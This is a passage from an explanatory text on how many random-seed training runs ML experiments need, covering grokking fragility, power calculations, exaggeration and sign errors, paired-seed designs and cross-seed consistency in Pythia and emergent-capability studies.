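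Changing the seed doesn't always vary everything the user expects. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports results over three seeds for a model that handles images and text, but discloses that the seed was never passed to the code that shuffles the data. All three runs therefore trained on the same batches in the same order, and the paper rightly treats its standard deviations as a lower bound. The problem would be more serious for a claim about onset, because an unusual stretch of text would reach every run at the same step.

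Repeating a run with the same seed is a poor substitute for a run with a new seed, because a nearly identical result mainly shows that the computation is repeatable. In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026), a 79-million-parameter language model reached a perplexity of 39.54 and a repeat with the same seed reached 39.50, while the standard deviation between seeds was 2.25. This is a single repeat, and Summers and Dinneen saw hardware arithmetic cause much more variation in image classifiers.

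Fine-tuning one checkpoint many times has a similar weakness. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of their models with 14 seeds each. Models that had generalized well or badly continued to do so almost regardless of the seed, and only the borderline ones varied much. The 14 results for one model are therefore weak evidence of how another pretraining run would have turned out. Yang and Park also paired the initial weights of ten runs with one another's data orders, and found that a run's success depended on the combination of the two rather than on either alone.

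### Ootani's study of grokking

Small differences in arithmetic matter most when the outcome is all or nothing. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) studied grokking, the delayed generalization that Nanda and colleagues had examined mainly in one model. Ootani fine-tuned a transformer with only 11,856 parameters, small enough to train hundreds of times, on modular arithmetic written as text, such as 7 + 5 = 2 for addition modulo 10. A run counted as a success if its accuracy on unseen problems ever reached 70%. Ootani reports success rates over ten or more seeds, except in some pilot experiments that used three to five.

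Success rates depended heavily on the set-up. For addition modulo 10, 20% of runs succeeded without weight decay (which pulls all weights towards zero), 90% succeeded with a decay of 0.1, and none succeeded with a decay of 1.0. The rates also depended on the share of possible problems in the training data. On one harder task, with a share of 20%, none of the three pilot runs succeeded, but three of ten later runs did.

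Ootani then changed only the order in which the computer adds numbers, by splitting the calculation over more processor threads. He ran each of 300 seeds once with one thread and once with four, using the same initial weights, data and batch order. The outcome flipped for 49 seeds. Accuracy fell from 80% to zero for one seed and rose from 25% to 100% for another.

The overall success rate barely changed, with 74 successes on one thread and 81 on four. Of the 49 seeds that flipped, 28 succeeded only on four threads and 21 only on one, a split that a fair coin would often produce (p = 0.39). The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.2 percentage points in favour of one thread to 6.9 in favour of four, so a small effect remains possible. Moving from a CPU to a GPU flipped 19 of 100 seeds, but the number of successes only went from 86 to 85. The number of flips ranged from 8 to 23 as Ootani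 moved the success threshold between 60% and 80%, but the overall success rate never changed detectably.

If the outcomes on one and four threads had been unrelated, about 115 of the 300 seeds would have flipped. Fewer did, so the seed still had considerable influence. When the processor changed, there were 19 flips in 100, not far from the 25 or so expected from unrelated outcomes, so keeping the seed preserved little. The success rate is stable in this set-up, but whether a particular seed succeeds depends partly on the machine.

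Ootani had nearly drawn three wrong conclusions. Changing the number of threads had seemed to cut success from 95% to 55%, and using a graphics processor had seemed to cut it from 95% to 45%, but both effects vanished in the paired comparisons above. The third wrong conclusion was that the model could not learn one of the tasks. Ootani counts this among the single-run conclusions that many seeds refuted, but more seeds alone would not have refuted it, because the task failed in all ten runs at the original settings. The model could learn the task when the training data covered 40% of the possible problems instead of about 8%. Repeating a run with new seeds guards against an unlucky seed, but not against a badly chosen setting that every run shares.

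The study is also relevant to the mechanism that Nanda and colleagues found. In Ootani's model, the vectors that represent the digits do not lie on the circles expected from the trigonometric method. Successful models had more periodic outputs than failed ones, but Ootani acknowledges that this is partly true by definition, since correct answers to modular arithmetic repeat. A model with vectors of only 16 numbers may be too small for the larger model's solution.

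These results come from one author, who tested one tiny model on arithmetic with single-digit answers. All the runs started from the same pretrained checkpoint, so the seeds changed which problems the model trained on and their order, but not the initial weights. By the standard of Yang and Park's experiment, the runs are repeated fine-tunings of a single pretraining run, and another checkpoint might have given different success rates. Ootani leaves open whether rounding can determine the outcome in large models, where its effects may average out over many more parameters.

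## How many runs are needed for an effect of a given size

The number of runs a claim requires depends on the kind of claim and, for a comparison, on the size of the difference relative to the variation between runs. Chen and colleagues needed only three runs per condition to show that their penalty raised the loss. Ootani ran 300 seeds on each of two settings and still couldn't rule out a difference of several points in success rate.

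### When every run agrees

Suppose a behaviour appears in all n runs of a design. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of this perfect record is pⁿ. At a success rate of 50%, five runs out of five would succeed only about 3% of the time, so such a record is evidence against a rate that low. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the rate at which the perfect record would have a probability of exactly 5%:

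p = 0.05^(1/n).

The bound is 37% for 3 runs, 55% for 5, 74% for 10 and 95% for 59. A single run gives a bound of only 5%, so it shows little more than that the behaviour can occur.

Nanda and colleagues' network generalized with all five seeds. By this calculation, their result supports a success rate of at least 55% for that set-up, so it is compatible with a true failure rate of two in five. If one of the five runs had failed, the lower bound would have dropped to 34%.

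The same arithmetic limits how often a behaviour could occur if it appears in none of n runs. The 95% upper bound on its rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 63% for three runs and 45% for five. On one of Ootani's harder tasks, none of three pilot runs succeeded, and then three of ten did. These results are consistent, because a true success rate of 30% produces three failures in a row about a third of the time.

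*Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) describes a common practice in nuclear engineering of running a simulation 59 times and taking the highest result as a safety limit. The chance that all 59 results fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5%. Using the second-highest result as the limit raises the number of runs to 93, and using the fourth-highest raises it to 153. If the highest result is to serve as a limit for the 99th percentile, 299 runs are needed. Hallee and Metzroth recommended 153 runs for their own laboratory's software, partly because the highest of 59 results tends to overshoot the 95th percentile by a wide margin.

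If 59 out of 59 training runs succeeded, or 150 out of 153, that would support a success rate of at least 95%. Nobody is likely to train a large language model 59 times, so a claim that a structure nearly always forms in such models needs evidence beyond a count of successes, such as the structure's appearance across many different designs.

### What three or five runs can show in a comparison

Suppose three runs of one design all form an induction head earlier than any of three runs of another. If the design made no difference, every way of dividing the six runs into two groups of three would be equally likely. Two of the 20 ways put the three earliest runs in the same group, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. This is a permutation test, and 0.10 is the smallest p-value it can give with three runs per design. The minimum is 0.029 (2/70) with four runs per design and 0.008 (2/252)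 with five.

A t-test can give a p-value below 0.05 when comparing three runs with three others because it assumes that outcomes are normally distributed across runs. Three runs are far too few to check this assumption, and in some set-ups the outcomes form two clusters instead.

Even with five runs, a significant result can be a false alarm. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, a tutorial on statistical power in reinforcement learning, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) ran the same program with two sets of five seeds, and Welch's t-test gave a p-value of 0.031 for the difference. A test at the 5% level should give a false alarm in 5% of comparisons between identical algorithms. To check the true rate, they repeatedly drew two groups from 42 runs of one algorithm. With groups of five, the t-test gave false alarms slightly more than 5% of the time. The bootstrap, which builds an interval by resampling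 the observed runs, did so about 10% of the time, and they advise against using it with fewer than 20 runs.

Confidence intervals are very wide at these sample sizes. The 95% t-interval for a mean extends t × s/√n on either side of the mean, where s is the standard deviation among the n observed runs. The multiplier t is 1.96 in a large sample but 2.78 with five runs and 4.30 with three, because s is less certain when estimated from fewer runs. The interval therefore extends about 2.5 standard deviations each way with three runs and 1.2 with five.

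In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model of about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They repeated the fine-tuning with three different seeds, changing nothing else, and the resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a Greek reasoning test. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 63 to 85.

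### The power formula

A researcher can calculate in advance how many runs a comparison will take. Suppose each of two designs gets n runs, and the between-run standard deviation is s. The standard error of the difference between the two means is s√(2/n). To reach p < 0.05 in a two-sided test, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true difference d must lie another 0.84 standard errors further out, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

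n ≈ 16 s²/d² runs per condition.

In *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, Lehr (1992) proposed that statisticians memorise this rule. Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed, and raising the power to 90% changes the 16 to 21. The rule slightly overstates the power of small samples. Lehr calculated that the true power is 72% when the rule gives six runs and 76% when it gives ten.

In the invented smeared-key example, the difference is 0.4 billion tokens and the standard deviation is 0.38 billion, so the formula gives 14.4. The researcher should have trained about 15 models of each design instead of five.

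The table compares the calculations so far. The last two columns are in units of the between-run standard deviation, and the minimum detectable effect is for a two-sided t-test with 80% power.

| Runs per condition | Lower bound on success rate if all succeed | Smallest two-sided permutation p-value | 95% interval for a mean, each way | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 0.10 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
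| 4 | 47% | 0.029 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 55% | 0.008 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 74% | 0.00001 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 86% | under 0.00001 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 59 | 95% | under 0.00001 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Colas and colleagues work through the procedure for two variants of an algorithm. In a pilot with five runs each, the means differed by 1,382 units of reward, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990, and the p-value was 0.1. They calculated that a one-sided test with five runs would miss a true difference of that size 51% of the time, and that ten runs would reduce this to 19%. With ten runs of each variant, the p-value was 0.0037.

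The formula's main weakness is that s must be estimated, and an estimate from a handful of runs is unreliable and tends to be too low. Colas and colleagues show that a pilot of five runs can easily underestimate s by 40%, which in one case would lead a researcher to plan 7 runs when 17 are needed. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, while Krishnamachari suggests about 10. Either number exceeds the total number of runs in most studies of training dynamics, so researchers will often have to take s from earlier work on similar models.

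Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that, for 90% power, they would need about 11 seeds per condition to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. But with three runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Putting those limits into the formula gives anything from 3 to about 400 seeds instead of 11. They couldn't run even the original numbers of seeds, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

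Yes-or-no outcomes require especially many runs. For a comparison of two success rates, s² in the formula becomes p(1 − p), where p is the average of the two rates. Telling 35% from 45% then takes 384 runs per condition. Larger differences take fewer runs. About eight per setting would be enough to distinguish Ootani's rates of 20% without weight decay and 90% with a little of it.

A graded measurement usually needs fewer runs than a pass/fail one. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained two kinds of agent to fetch an object in a small grid world, using 30 seeds for each. Detecting a gap in the agents' final success rate would take 3 seeds for a gap of 20 percentage points, 11 for 10 points and 43 for 5 points. Reveron-Fonseca also counted the task as "acquired" once an agent's score passed a threshold at two checkpoints in a row. Detecting a 10-point gap in the share of runs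 that acquired the task would take 93 seeds. This pass/fail verdict was mostly noise from the test itself, and replaying the same saved checkpoints changed it for 8 of the 30 agents of one kind.

### Raw and standardised effect sizes

The power formula depends only on the standardised effect size, d/s, which is the difference divided by the between-run standard deviation. The largest accuracy effect that Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured was about 1.4 standard deviations. Their fine-tuning also shortened the model's written reasoning from a median of 1,010 words to between 132 and 152, depending on the seed. A single run would have been enough to establish that change, which is about 80 standard deviations.

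The number of runs needed depends on the effect standardised by the between-run standard deviation, not the per-prompt one. In the earlier example, these were 4 and 40 points, so a 10-point difference is a standardised effect of 2.5 by the first and 0.25 by the second. Standardised effects estimated from small samples are too large on average, by about 25% with three runs per condition, because the sample standard deviation they are divided by is sometimes very small by chance.

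Whether a difference is large enough to matter depends on the raw effect. In Reveron-Fonseca's study, an agent with a memory beat a smaller one without by 25 points. The gap was only 3.3 points when the memory-free agent was the same size and also received the current time step as an input. This smaller gap was statistically significant (p = 0.041 after correction for multiple tests), but Reveron-Fonseca had decided in advance that claiming the task requires remembering what the agent has seen would take a gap of at least 15 points, and therefore reported the claim as unsupported. Without that threshold, the same p-value could have been taken as confirmation.

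### Exaggerated sizes and wrong signs

When a study has few runs, only a large observed difference can reach significance. In the smeared-key example with five runs per design, the observed difference has to exceed about 0.55 billion tokens if the sample standard deviation is 0.38 billion. If the true difference is 0.4 billion, an estimate that matches it exactly won't be significant. The estimates that reach significance average about 0.64 billion, or 1.6 times the true difference.

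Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this factor the exaggeration ratio. They also define an error of sign, in which a significant result points in the wrong direction. With 80% power, the exaggeration ratio is 1.12 and errors of sign almost never happen. Exaggeration becomes a serious problem below about 50% power, and errors of sign below about 10%. If the true difference in the smeared-key example were only 0.1 billion tokens, the power would be about 6%. Significant results would then exaggerate the difference about fivefold on average, and around 15% of them would favour the slower design.

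Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had a daughter first 56% of the time, against 48% for everyone else. This 8-point difference was statistically significant, but earlier research on sex ratios suggested that any true difference would be well under 1 point. Gelman and Carlin calculate that even if the true difference were a full point, a significant result from this survey would have a 19% chance of having the wrong sign and would exaggerate the effect about eightfold.

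These calculations require guessing the true effect from information outside the study, which is hard in a young field. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, cites a later statement by Gelman that the value of the calculations is fundamentally rhetorical and that he would not use them in practice. Their main lesson is still that a researcher who reports only the significant results of a low-powered study will overstate effects, and this holds whatever the true effects are.

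For the same reason, a pilot with a significant result is a poor source for the effect size in a power calculation. Someone who entered the exaggerated 0.64 billion tokens into the formula would plan 6 runs per design instead of 15, and the follow-up would probably miss a real effect.

Even without a significance filter, a comparison of single runs can easily get the direction wrong. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model that operates websites from screenshots. Before training, the model almost never clicked a filter for remote jobs on a copy of a job site. An earlier draft reported 0 correct clicks in 14 after one training run and concluded that changing the model's weights could not fix this. Sahu and Pandey then repeated the training with five seeds and tested each model on new screenshots. The models clicked correctly at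 rates of 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76, against 0.05 for the untrained model. The first run had been unlucky, and they retracted the claim.

They report a mean of 0.53 with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.63. That interval is too narrow for a claim about the training method, because it comes from resampling 105 pooled answers (21 screenshots for each of five models) as if they were independent. A t-interval over the five runs extends from about 0.05 to the maximum of 1. The corrected claim that training can fix the problem is safe, since one model has a rate of 0.86, but how well the method works on average remains almost unknown.

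Sahu and Pandey also estimated how many runs more ambitious claims would need. Five runs or fewer were enough to show that a repair beat the untrained model, but telling apart two of their tasks, whose success rates differed by about 0.18, would take about 46 runs per task. The estimate depends on what varies between runs. When they drew each run's training data from a single batch instead of collecting fresh data, the standard deviation on the hardest task fell from 0.36 to 0.18. A researcher who used the lower figure would plan only a quarter of the runs needed for a claim about fresh data.

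They calculated that, with a standard deviation of about 0.3, a true improvement of 7.7 points would appear as a deterioration in 33–44% of single-run comparisons, and even a 20-point improvement would do so in 25–34%. They chose 7.7 points because another group had published an improvement of that size. They didn't rerun that group's experiment, so the calculation applies to it only if its runs vary as much as their own did.

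### Pairing runs by seed

Researchers can often use fewer runs by training both designs with the same seeds and analysing the difference within each pair. If a data order delays onset by a similar amount in both models, the delay cancels in the subtraction. Correlation between runs that share a data order makes their average less precise, as Bouthillier and colleagues found, but it makes the estimated difference between designs more precise.

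Let ρ be the correlation between the two designs' results across seeds. If both designs have the standard deviation s, the mean difference over n pairs has the variance 2s²(1 − ρ)/n, and the power formula becomes

n ≈ 16 s²(1 − ρ)/d² pairs.

With a correlation of 0.75, the smeared-key example would need about 4 pairs of runs instead of 15 runs per design. An exact calculation for the t-test, which accounts for the small sample, gives 6 pairs instead of 16 runs per design.

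Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured this correlation in a simulated economy whose government learns its own tax policy. Comparisons of versions with and without a universal basic income, using 22 shared seeds, gave correlations between 0.68 and 0.99. In one comparison, basic income lowered a standard index of wealth inequality by 0.039. The same runs gave a 95% interval for the change of −0.052 to −0.027 when the analysis used the pairing, and −0.097 to 0.018 when it ignored the pairing. Sharma tentatively suggests that the seed largely determines which of a few tax regimes the government settles into, and that adding basic income changes only the details.

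Pairing runs by seed does not always produce such high correlations. Reveron-Fonseca also paired runs by seed, but the gap between the two agents varied about as much as it would have between unrelated runs. The agents' standard deviations were 8.7 and 8.2 points, so independent runs would give a standard deviation of about 12 for the gap, which matches the printed interval. The two agents had different architectures, so the same random numbers probably affected them differently. Pairing by seed is more promising when two designs share the same weights and differ in one detail of their training.

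Pairing reduces power slightly if the correlation is zero, and more if it is negative. Pairing also limits how small an exact p-value can be. The paired permutation test uses every way of reversing the signs of the n differences, so its smallest two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ. That is 0.06 for five pairs, compared with 0.008 for five unpaired runs of each design, so the paired test needs at least six pairs to reach 0.05.

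### A model design

Speck and Shepard's *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) is a good template for a controlled study of training. To test how a single training example affects the finished model, they trained 32 copies of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, using the same eight seeds in each of four conditions. In three conditions, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch at step 200 of 9,536. The replacement contained a 194-token passage about a person who appears in the training data, a similar passage about an invented person, or random characters. In the fourth condition, they left the batch unchanged.

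This is a very strict form of pairing. Speck and Shepard verified that all four runs with a given seed had identical weights up to the replacement. The later computation was repeatable, so any later difference between two of these runs must come from the replaced row. The eight seeds are still necessary because the same row might have a different effect in a run with another seed.

Before training any model, the researchers registered one main comparison, between the real-person and invented-person passages, and one main measure, the loss barrier between each finished model and the untouched model with the same seed. They blended the two models' weights in 21 evenly spaced proportions and recorded how far the loss rose above a straight line between the two models' losses. Because they registered only one comparison, they needed no correction for multiple tests. They reported the minimum detectable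 effect, 0.032, next to the result.

For comparison, Speck and Shepard calculated the same loss barrier between untouched models with different seeds and got an average of 4.93. The average barrier between a model with a replaced row and its untouched twin was 0.148, or 3% of that. By this measure, replacing one row of text matters far less than changing the seed. The effect of replacing a row looks larger when measured by the straight-line distance between the weights, which reached 44% of the distance between seeds. The 28 comparisons between seeds come from only eight models, so the researchers rightly don't treat them as 28 independent observations.

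Pairing barely reduced the number of runs needed for the main measure, because the correlation within seeds was close to zero even though the runs had been identical for 199 steps. Speck and Shepard concluded that they should use future runs to test more pairs of passages rather than more seeds. Their study has only one pair of passages, so eight seeds can't show whether the result holds for others. They also registered the comparison as one between a true and a false passage, then reinterpreted it as one between a known and an unknown person after seeing the result. The passages differ in both respects, so the design can't separate the two.

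### Reading a null result

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that an effect is absent, so readers of a null result should look at the confidence interval. If the interval contains only differences too small to matter, the study is good evidence against an important effect. If it includes both zero and a difference large enough to matter, the study is inconclusive.

The main comparison of Speck and Shepard gave a difference of 0.0068 in the barrier, with a p-value of 0.51 and a 95% t-interval from −0.016 to 0.030. Even the upper limit is less than 1% of the barrier between seeds, so by that measure the choice between these two passages made very little difference to the finished model. The result is weaker when compared with the replaced row's own effect of 0.148, because the upper limit is a fifth of that effect.

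They also tested whether the models remembered the passages. Fifty steps after the replacement, models that had seen a passage predicted it better than models that had seen the other one. The advantage was 0.039 nats for the invented person and 0.044 for the real one, and it appeared with all eight seeds. By the end of training, neither difference was significant. For the invented person, this is good evidence that the advantage faded, since the minimum detectable effect was 0.025 and the interval implied by the printed figures, −0.009 to 0.028, excludes the original 0.039. For the real person, the original advantage of 0.044 could have persisted in full, since the interval runs from about −0.067 to 0.048, and the test might well have missed it, since the minimum detectable effect was 0.079.

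The minimum detectable effect should be calculated from the variation between runs. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026), which evaluates ways of crediting the individual steps of a task, reports minimum detectable effects from 7.8 to 36.4 percentage points for its six comparisons, each with three pairs of runs. Treating the 128 test tasks of three runs as 384 independent observations would have given 7.0 points, which the paper calls optimistic.

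*A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026), a study of models that encode droplet shapes, uses three seeds per model and is suitably cautious in its claims. It counts a difference as significant only when it exceeds two standard deviations, and it treats a null result as evidence only against a large effect. The two-standard-deviation threshold would miss a true difference of exactly that size almost half the time.

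After a null result, it is more useful to calculate a study's power to detect an effect that would matter than its power to detect the effect it observed. Gelman and Carlin note that the latter calculation is often used to explain away a non-significant finding. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compared a new training method with four others and found no significant difference with five seeds. A simulation based on those seeds then estimated the power to detect a difference if the other methods' worst-case results were really 1.5 times as large as the new method's. The power was 33% with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. When the researchers ran fifteen seeds, the new method differed significantly from all four, with every p-value below 0.002.

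## What repeats across seeds and what does not

Few groups can afford to measure how much a language model's training runs differ. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured this by extending Pythia, the suite in which Tigges and colleagues had studied one run per size. It added nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten per size. Each run has its own initial weights and data order.

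### Ten runs at each of five sizes

At every model size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests began to rise around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and the curves for different seeds mostly lay close together. The researchers also trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict properties such as a word's part of speech from a model's internal activity. The probes began to improve at about the same step, and most had levelled off by step 10,000.

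To compare whole runs, they used a method from *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023). It reduces each checkpoint to a few statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and variance. It then fits a hidden Markov model, which treats training as moving through a small number of unseen states, each with its own typical statistics. By this measure, two runs develop alike if they pass through the same states at similar steps. The table shows when the Pythia runs changed state, in thousands of steps, with the variation between seeds after the ± sign.

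| Parameters | State 0 to 1 | State 1 to 2 | State 2 to 3 | State 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31M | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70M | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160M | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410M, without two outliers | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

Each run lasted 143,000 steps, so at the four smaller sizes the spread is at most 2.4% of the run's length. This small spread is the best evidence that one run can represent others. As with Olsson and colleagues' models, part of the regularity may come from the learning-rate schedule, which every run shared. Van der Wal and colleagues noticed that the rate of change in the models' representations roughly followed that schedule.

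The 410M models are less regular, even without the two outliers. Their mean is 18,000 steps, with a spread of 22,600. Since no run can change state before step zero, most runs must have changed state early and a few much later, so the mean may not describe any of them.

The two outliers were the only runs with loss spikes (sudden jumps in the loss during training), and they ended with unusually low accuracy. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* also identifies one of them, seed 3, as the exception to an otherwise stable pattern, and attributes the difference to the run's failure. Leaving out such runs is reasonable in a study of how healthy runs develop, but a developer who can afford only one run also needs to know how often runs fail. Here, two of the ten runs at the largest size failed, and none of the forty at the smaller sizes did.

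The rule for finding outliers can catch a lone failure but misses a cluster of them. It flags a run if its final accuracy on one of four tests lies more than two standard deviations from the mean for its size. If three runs in ten failed equally badly and the other seven scored alike, each failure would lie only 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, because the failures widen the spread.

The outlier runs' weight statistics departed from the usual sequence long before their accuracy fell. This was of limited use as a warning, because the researchers needed data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final accuracy reliably.

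The suite includes models labeled as varying only in their initial weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that these models vary in neither initial weights nor data order, so agreement among them is closer to agreement between repeats of one seed. If *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence* relied on them, its finding that changing the initial weights hardly matters is much weaker than it appears. The ten main runs at each size do not have this problem.

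### When a structure forms and where

The timing of some internal structures also repeats well. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied previous-token heads, which induction heads depend on, in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. Trott measured how much of each head's attention went to the previous token in sentences from ten stories, and scored each model by its best head. This score rose at around step 1,000 in every model, and the curves of two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99.

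The position of the best head was less consistent. In the 14M model, it appeared in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Trott concludes that the timing of these heads is systematic but their location is not. Taking the best head probably makes the timing look steadier, because the score can come from any head in the model.

A correlation of 0.99 is also weaker evidence about timing than it may seem, because any two curves that start low and end high will correlate strongly. With only 16 checkpoints, most from the first 1,000 steps, two seeds could differ in onset by a few hundred steps and still have nearly identical curves. The result supports the claim that previous-token attention appears early in training, at roughly the same stage in all these models, but not a claim about the exact step.

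For induction heads, the training settings matter far more than the seed. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size B (the number of text sequences per update) and the context size C (the number of tokens per sequence). They found that induction heads form after about

U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

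updates. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%. A window such as Olsson and colleagues' 2.5 to 5 billion tokens therefore can't be expected to hold under other settings.

Most of the models behind this formula were single runs. Aoyama and colleagues then trained two more seeds for six combinations of batch and context size, and the onset changed little between seeds. Predicted and observed onsets had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. When the onset depends much more on the settings than on the seed, it makes sense to use most of the computation for single runs at many settings, with a few repeats to check the variation between seeds.

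Claims about particular heads need more repeats than claims about timing. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small language models 50 times per architecture. They compared each head's attention patterns on 100 prompts with those of every head in the same layer of another run, and kept the highest similarity. In one eight-layer model, this similarity averaged about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Keeping the best of several matches raises the scores, so heads in the middle layers may correspond even less closely across runs.

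Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, was much more stable than the heads. In deep layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more to the model than others in the same layer. A similar contrast appears in *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which maps the internal organisation of a small language model as it trains. Four seeds shared the same large-scale structure, but their curves differed most once the responses to different kinds of text had begun to separate.

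### Models that improve and grow apart

Runs with similar accuracy can answer the same question differently. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there. On a four-choice test with evenly spread answers, a kappa of 0.5 means two models choose the same answer to about 62% of the questions. The researchers suspect the early peak arose because the untrained models all began with the same wrong default answer.

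*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the probabilities that Pythia models assign to every possible next token, using five of the ten seeds at each size and a sample of 4,662 tokens. The difference between two models with probabilities p and q is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/q) weighted by p. It is zero when the models make identical predictions.

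The seeds went through four phases. Until about step 16, they barely changed. Between steps 16 and 256, they converged quickly as all of them learned how common each token is. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they diverged sharply as they began to use the context. After that, they slowly converged again, at about the time induction heads form. The larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had begun. Fehlauer and colleagues caution that the learning rate was still rising during the fastest changes, so the schedule may have helped shape these phases.

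The loss fell throughout, even while the models' predictions diverged. Suppose, for example, that two models each give the correct token a probability of 0.1 in two equally common contexts. Then one model learns the first context and the other learns the second, each raising the probability there to 0.9. The average loss of both models falls from 2.30 to 1.20 nats, while the divergence between them rises from zero to 1.76 nats if all the wrong tokens count as one alternative. The loss curves alone would not show that the models had learned different things.

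The average divergence also hides differences between kinds of word. The Pythia models' predictions converged for frequent tokens and for function words such as determiners and pronouns. They converged less for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and for infrequent tokens they ended further apart than they started. A single run is therefore a better guide to other runs' behavior on common grammatical words than on rare terms.

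### Skills that some runs never learn

The strongest evidence against relying on one run comes from skills that a model either acquires or doesn't. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, those that could add the longer numbers and those that mostly could not. A counting task with 250 seeds per size gave similar results.

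As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. This matters because scaling studies usually do only one run at each size. Suppose the true success rate at five successive sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A study with one run per size has a 57% chance of seeing only failures up to some size and only successes beyond it. The researcher would probably report that the ability emerges at that size, even though the true rate rises by the same amount at every step. Another researcher repeating the study could easily see the jump at a different size.

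Although the change was gradual in some respects, runs that succeeded at addition appeared suddenly once the models had three layers or two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues take this as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs just above that minimum still failed, so a study with a single run there would probably have placed it too high.

To test larger language models without training each from scratch, Zhao and colleagues replaced the weights in the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5, a public model, with random ones. They then continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture with the 500-million-parameter version. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most runs scored near zero. At 10%, one cluster of runs stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more.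 Above 20%, every run scored about as well as guessing or better. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version, every run already reached that level at 10%.

Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the runs near zero had failed to answer in the required format. The split therefore mostly reflects whether the model learned to give a valid answer, and much less its knowledge. Like Ootani's runs, all 80 started from one pretrained model, so they don't show how often Qwen2.5 would acquire the skill if its developers repeated the original training.

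A pass mark can create an artificial split, so Zhao and colleagues also examined the loss on the MMLU questions, which has no pass mark, and still found two clusters. The ordinary training losses of the same models formed a single smooth peak, so nobody could have told from them that some runs had missed the skill.

Similar splits appear in models trained from scratch. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested ten Pythia seeds per size on tasks with one prompt each. In one task, the model sees the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8 again, and has to predict the final 9. Some of the smaller models had not succeeded by the end of training. All ten runs at 160M parameters and all ten at 410M succeeded, but the step at which they first did so varied widely. Larger models succeeded earlier on average.

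To find out what the models lacked before the jump in performance, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the jump. Their explanation is that a run has to find a rare useful attention pattern, and that the search takes longer with some seeds than with others. This resembles the two-weight example, in which the random initial weights affected the timing of the onset but not the shape of the curve.

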